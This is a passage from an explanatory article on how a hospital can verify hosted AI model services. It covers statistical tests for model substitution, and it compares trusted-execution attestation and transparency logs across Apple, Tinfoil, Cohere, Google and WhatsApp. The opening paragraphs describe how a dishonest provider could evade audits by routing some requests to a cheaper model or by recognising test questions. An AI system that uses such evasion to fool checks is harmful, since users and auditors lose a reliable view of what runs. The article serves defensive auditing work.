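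A dishonest provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from a quantised copy, their statistical test gave a positive result about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider.

The provider can also recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model for those. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this harder by using ordinary questions, each asked only once. According to Miao and colleagues, however, this test assumes the auditor has a copy of the genuine model, which the hospital does not have.

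Honest services can fail tests too. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, a small change in settings could trigger an alarm. Cai and colleagues found that, even with random word choice turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the same model.

The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words reveal more about it than its text does. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available without special hardware, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses them to look for changes from a single word of output. The hospital's approved settings disable this output, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text of the first word. Both methods compare a service with its own earlier behavior, so the hospital could use the second without a copy of the lab's weights.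 It could then detect a change since its acceptance test, but not tell whether the change was an approved update.

Users can't detect a build that copies patient records by testing its answers, because copying doesn't change them. Cai and colleagues conclude that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the most robust check on model substitution, if providers are willing to offer attestation. In their trial with a small model, the TEE reduced throughput by 15 per cent when handling one request at a time, but by less than 3 per cent when handling 64 at once.

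### What an attestation can establish

How much a user learns from an attestation depends on what the provider publishes. In this table, each row assumes that the user has also established everything above it:

| What the user can establish | What the user needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | The manufacturer's certificates | It could be running any software |
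| It runs a known version of the code | A published reference value | That version could copy every prompt |
| Outsiders can inspect the code | Source code that compiles to the measured program | Inspectors could miss a fault, or the weights could change |
| The weights stay constant | A root hash that measured code enforces | The model could be a different one from the one advertised |
| The weights are a particular public model | A public copy from which to calculate the same hash | The model could still give bad answers |

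Many services that advertise "confidential" AI could truthfully claim the first row, but the hospital can learn almost nothing about its records from that row alone. To learn whether the service keeps them, the hospital needs the third row and somebody competent to have read the code.

#### What the hash of secret weights tells a user

The lab's weights are secret, so the hospital can get no further than the fourth row. If the attested settings contain the root hash `9f3c…` throughout October, the hospital knows that the machine accepted only the package with that hash all month. It doesn't know whether the package contains 70 billion weights or 7 billion, whether the lab had already quantised them, or what the lab trained the model on. The hash would also have stayed constant all month if the lab had supplied a cheaper model from the first day.

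The hash becomes more useful if the hospital links its own tests to it. The hospital's client can record the attested hash while doctors check, say, 500 summaries. It can then accept only that hash with the same code and settings, so the results of the check still apply months later. The hospital can also use attested audit results for the same hash.

The hospital also has to know whether other customers see the same hash, because a dishonest lab could give each customer a different model whose hash never changed. If the lab publishes its hashes in a transparency log and clients accept only logged hashes, anyone can see how many versions exist.

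### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a public transparency log. An iPhone encrypts each request only to machines whose attested measurements are in the log. To spy on one user with a special build, Apple would have to put that build in the log, where researchers could find it. Otherwise, the user's phone would not send requests to machines running it.

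Apple promised in its 2024 description of the service to publish the binaries within 90 days of logging them. If Apple logs a release on 1 October and starts using it that day, phones could send requests to it until 30 December before any outside researcher has inspected the binaries. A phone can check that a release is in the log, but not whether anyone has found it safe, so the log works mainly as a deterrent.

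Critics object that outsiders can't rebuild the service from published source code and compare the result with what Apple runs. Apple has published the source of some components, but researchers have to analyse the binaries to find out what the rest do. This takes more skill than reading source code and makes a hidden fault easier to miss. The objection is fair, although analysing a binary has the advantage that the researcher studies the program that actually runs.

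#### The extension to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, which use machines Apple did not build. Apple keeps a ledger of the hardware there to reduce the risk of a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a machine before or during delivery. Nobody can erase the record of a machine, even one added for only a day.

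The hardware includes Google's Titan security chip as well as the Intel and NVIDIA chips. Apple requires two independent roots of trust for sensitive components, so a thief who stole one vendor's signing key would still need another's.

Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input. An attacker who uses a malformed request to take over the program that handles it still has to break into that machine to reach the keys.

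Apple plans to publish all the binaries for this version too, and to give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. Until now, researchers could run the software in a virtual machine on a Mac, which can't show how the real data centre behaves. Google Cloud says the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. If outsiders can build that software and get the same measurements, this would address some of the critics' concerns, but not all, because Apple's program for handling requests is separate from the host software and runs inside the confidential VM.

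### Tinfoil's chain from public settings to the client

Tinfoil lets customers follow a release from its public settings file to the machine that answers them:

1. Tinfoil puts the settings file in a public GitHub repository.
2. Its release workflow signs the expected measurements and records them in Sigstore's public log.
3. A machine starts with these settings and produces an attestation.
4. The customer's client checks the attestation against the processor manufacturer's certificate, which is built into the client. It also checks the signature on the published measurements and compares the two sets.
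5. The client confirms that its encrypted connection uses the public key in the attestation, and only then sends the prompt.

Tinfoil runs proxies that store copies of the certificates and published measurements to save time. Customers don't have to trust them, because the client checks everything the proxies supply. A malicious proxy could stop the service by withholding a certificate, but it couldn't forge one.

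For public models, customers can perform the check in the last row of the table by repeating the packaging with Modelwrap. Tinfoil's system image is also reproducible byte for byte.

The customer's client checks a router, which runs in its own TEE and in turn checks the model's machine before forwarding the prompt. The router's measured program includes the list of which repository belongs to which model, so Tinfoil can't redirect a model to another repository without changing the router's measurement.

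But the router accepts the latest release from that repository. Suppose Tinfoil publishes a new release that turns on prompt logging. The router would accept machines running it, and the customer's client would keep sending prompts because the router had not changed. The new settings would be public, so an alert customer could notice them, perhaps after several hours. A hospital that wants to approve each release first would need a client or router that accepts only releases on the hospital's list.

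Customers can query the router for the releases it currently accepts, and each response identifies the machine that produced it. They may be unable to check that machine directly, because Tinfoil restricts incoming connections to it. Tinfoil doesn't name an outside audit in its documentation of this system.

### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Cohere gives customers a proxy to run on their own machines. The proxy checks the attestation, encrypts each request so that only the TEE can read it, and decrypts the answer. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two versions of the check.

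On AMD processors, the proxy sends a fresh challenge, receives the raw evidence and compares it with an approved policy. It checks the processor's signature itself and asks an NVIDIA service to assess the GPU. On Intel processors, a service called Intel Trust Authority compares the evidence with the policy and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy checks. Customers then rely on Intel both to make the processor and to judge its evidence. Intel can supply proof that its service ran unmodified software, but that proof also comes from Intel hardware.

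Cohere publishes the policies, which contain the expected measurements, as signed releases in a public repository. The proxy for AMD machines refuses a policy without a valid signature. As with Tinfoil, the signature shows that a release came from the provider's publishing process, not that the hospital has approved it.

Kerner reported that Cohere planned to publish its serving software. Cohere's documentation now describes the virtual machine image, the container policy and the serving program as open source and reproducible, so customers can rebuild them and compare the measurements. Every answer comes with an attestation certificate that a customer's own program can check.

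The list of measured items includes the firmware, kernel, serving program, container policy and GPU software, but not the model's weights. A customer who wants the weights to stay the same should therefore read the published code to see whether it checks them against a hash.

Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere among the parties that customers don't need to trust. This is true only if somebody outside the company has rebuilt and read the software and examined the proxy. Cohere acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform is closed source, so attestation can identify its version but outsiders can't inspect it. Neither document names an outside audit.

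### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs AI features for Pixel phones on a system that combines AMD-based TEEs with TPUs, its own AI chips. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the TPU machines have a hardened design that Google considers comparable to a TEE.

The user relies on Google to check the servers' measurements, because the phone doesn't compare them with a public list. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group, explains that the phone's software contains a public key. Google's key service uses the matching private key only for servers that Borg Prime, Google's internal system for assigning work, has authorised after checking their attestations.

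Google publishes hashes of the server programs in a public ledger before those programs handle requests. This prevents Google from quietly changing its account of what it released, but an outsider can't tell from a hash what a program does. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it gave internal access could verify the running system. Google said it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. Its description doesn't mention hashes of model weights.

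The audit took 100 person-days and produced 11 findings, three of medium risk and the rest lower. It didn't cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD platform. Two of the auditors' observations bear directly on what an outsider could verify:

- Google's instructions for checking the ledger didn't explain how to recognise the genuine signing keys, so a program signed with an attacker's key could have passed.
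- Some programs might rely on settings that the ledger didn't cover. The auditors couldn't tell whether any of these settings affected security.

Google also tries to prevent attackers from singling out one person's requests. Relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly hide the user's network address from Google. The auditors found that someone inside Google might still link a user to a request by comparing times, especially when few people are using the service. Google replied that the large number of users makes this difficult.

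Anderson and colleagues concluded that users have strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still choose to expose their data. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. With such a system, the hospital could worry less about the cloud company's administrators, but it would still have to trust the company's management.

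### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Cloudflare, an outside company, keeps the transparency log for WhatsApp's AI service, so Meta can't rewrite the log's history on its own. The service now starts only if the model has a valid proof from this log. This gives users evidence that Meta has logged the model, but they can't tell which model it is or how well it works.

Trail of Bits and NCC Group have both audited the service. When Trail of Bits checked Meta's fixes, outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce the images, so users couldn't do the check in the third row of the table.

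### The five services compared

| Service | What is attested? | Are the weights identified? | Who publishes the reference values? | Who supplies the checking software? | Who has audited it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Server software, and host software too in Google's data centres | Apple protects them like its code, but they are private | Apple, in a public log | Apple, as part of its devices | Researchers can inspect the binaries and earn rewards for faults |
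| Tinfoil | Firmware, system image and settings; measured code checks the GPU and weights | Yes, and anyone can reproduce the hash of a public model | Tinfoil, in Sigstore's public log | Tinfoil, as open-source code | Its documentation names nobody |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Firmware, kernel, serving program, container policy and GPU | Cohere doesn't list them among the measurements | Cohere, in signed public releases | Cohere, as a proxy on the customer's machines | Its documentation names nobody |
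| Google Private AI Compute | Server programs and machines, checked by Google's own systems | Google's description doesn't mention it | Google uses internal values and publishes program hashes | Google, on the phone and in its data centres | NCC Group, hired by Google |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | The virtual machine image; the machine checks the model and prompts against the log | By a log entry, but they are private | Meta, in a log kept by Cloudflare | Meta, in the WhatsApp app | Trail of Bits and NCC Group |

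The provider supplies the checking software for all five. If an update to that software left out the comparison, the user would see the same answers and might never notice. Phone users can do little except rely on researchers who examine the apps. A hospital can compile an open-source client itself and load its own list of reference values.

The hospital should then test whether its client refuses a machine that is not on the list. The lab could start a test machine with one byte changed in its settings file, for example so that it reads `log_prompts=1`, and the hospital could try to send it an invented patient's record. If the test machine receives the record, the client isn't protecting real patients' records.
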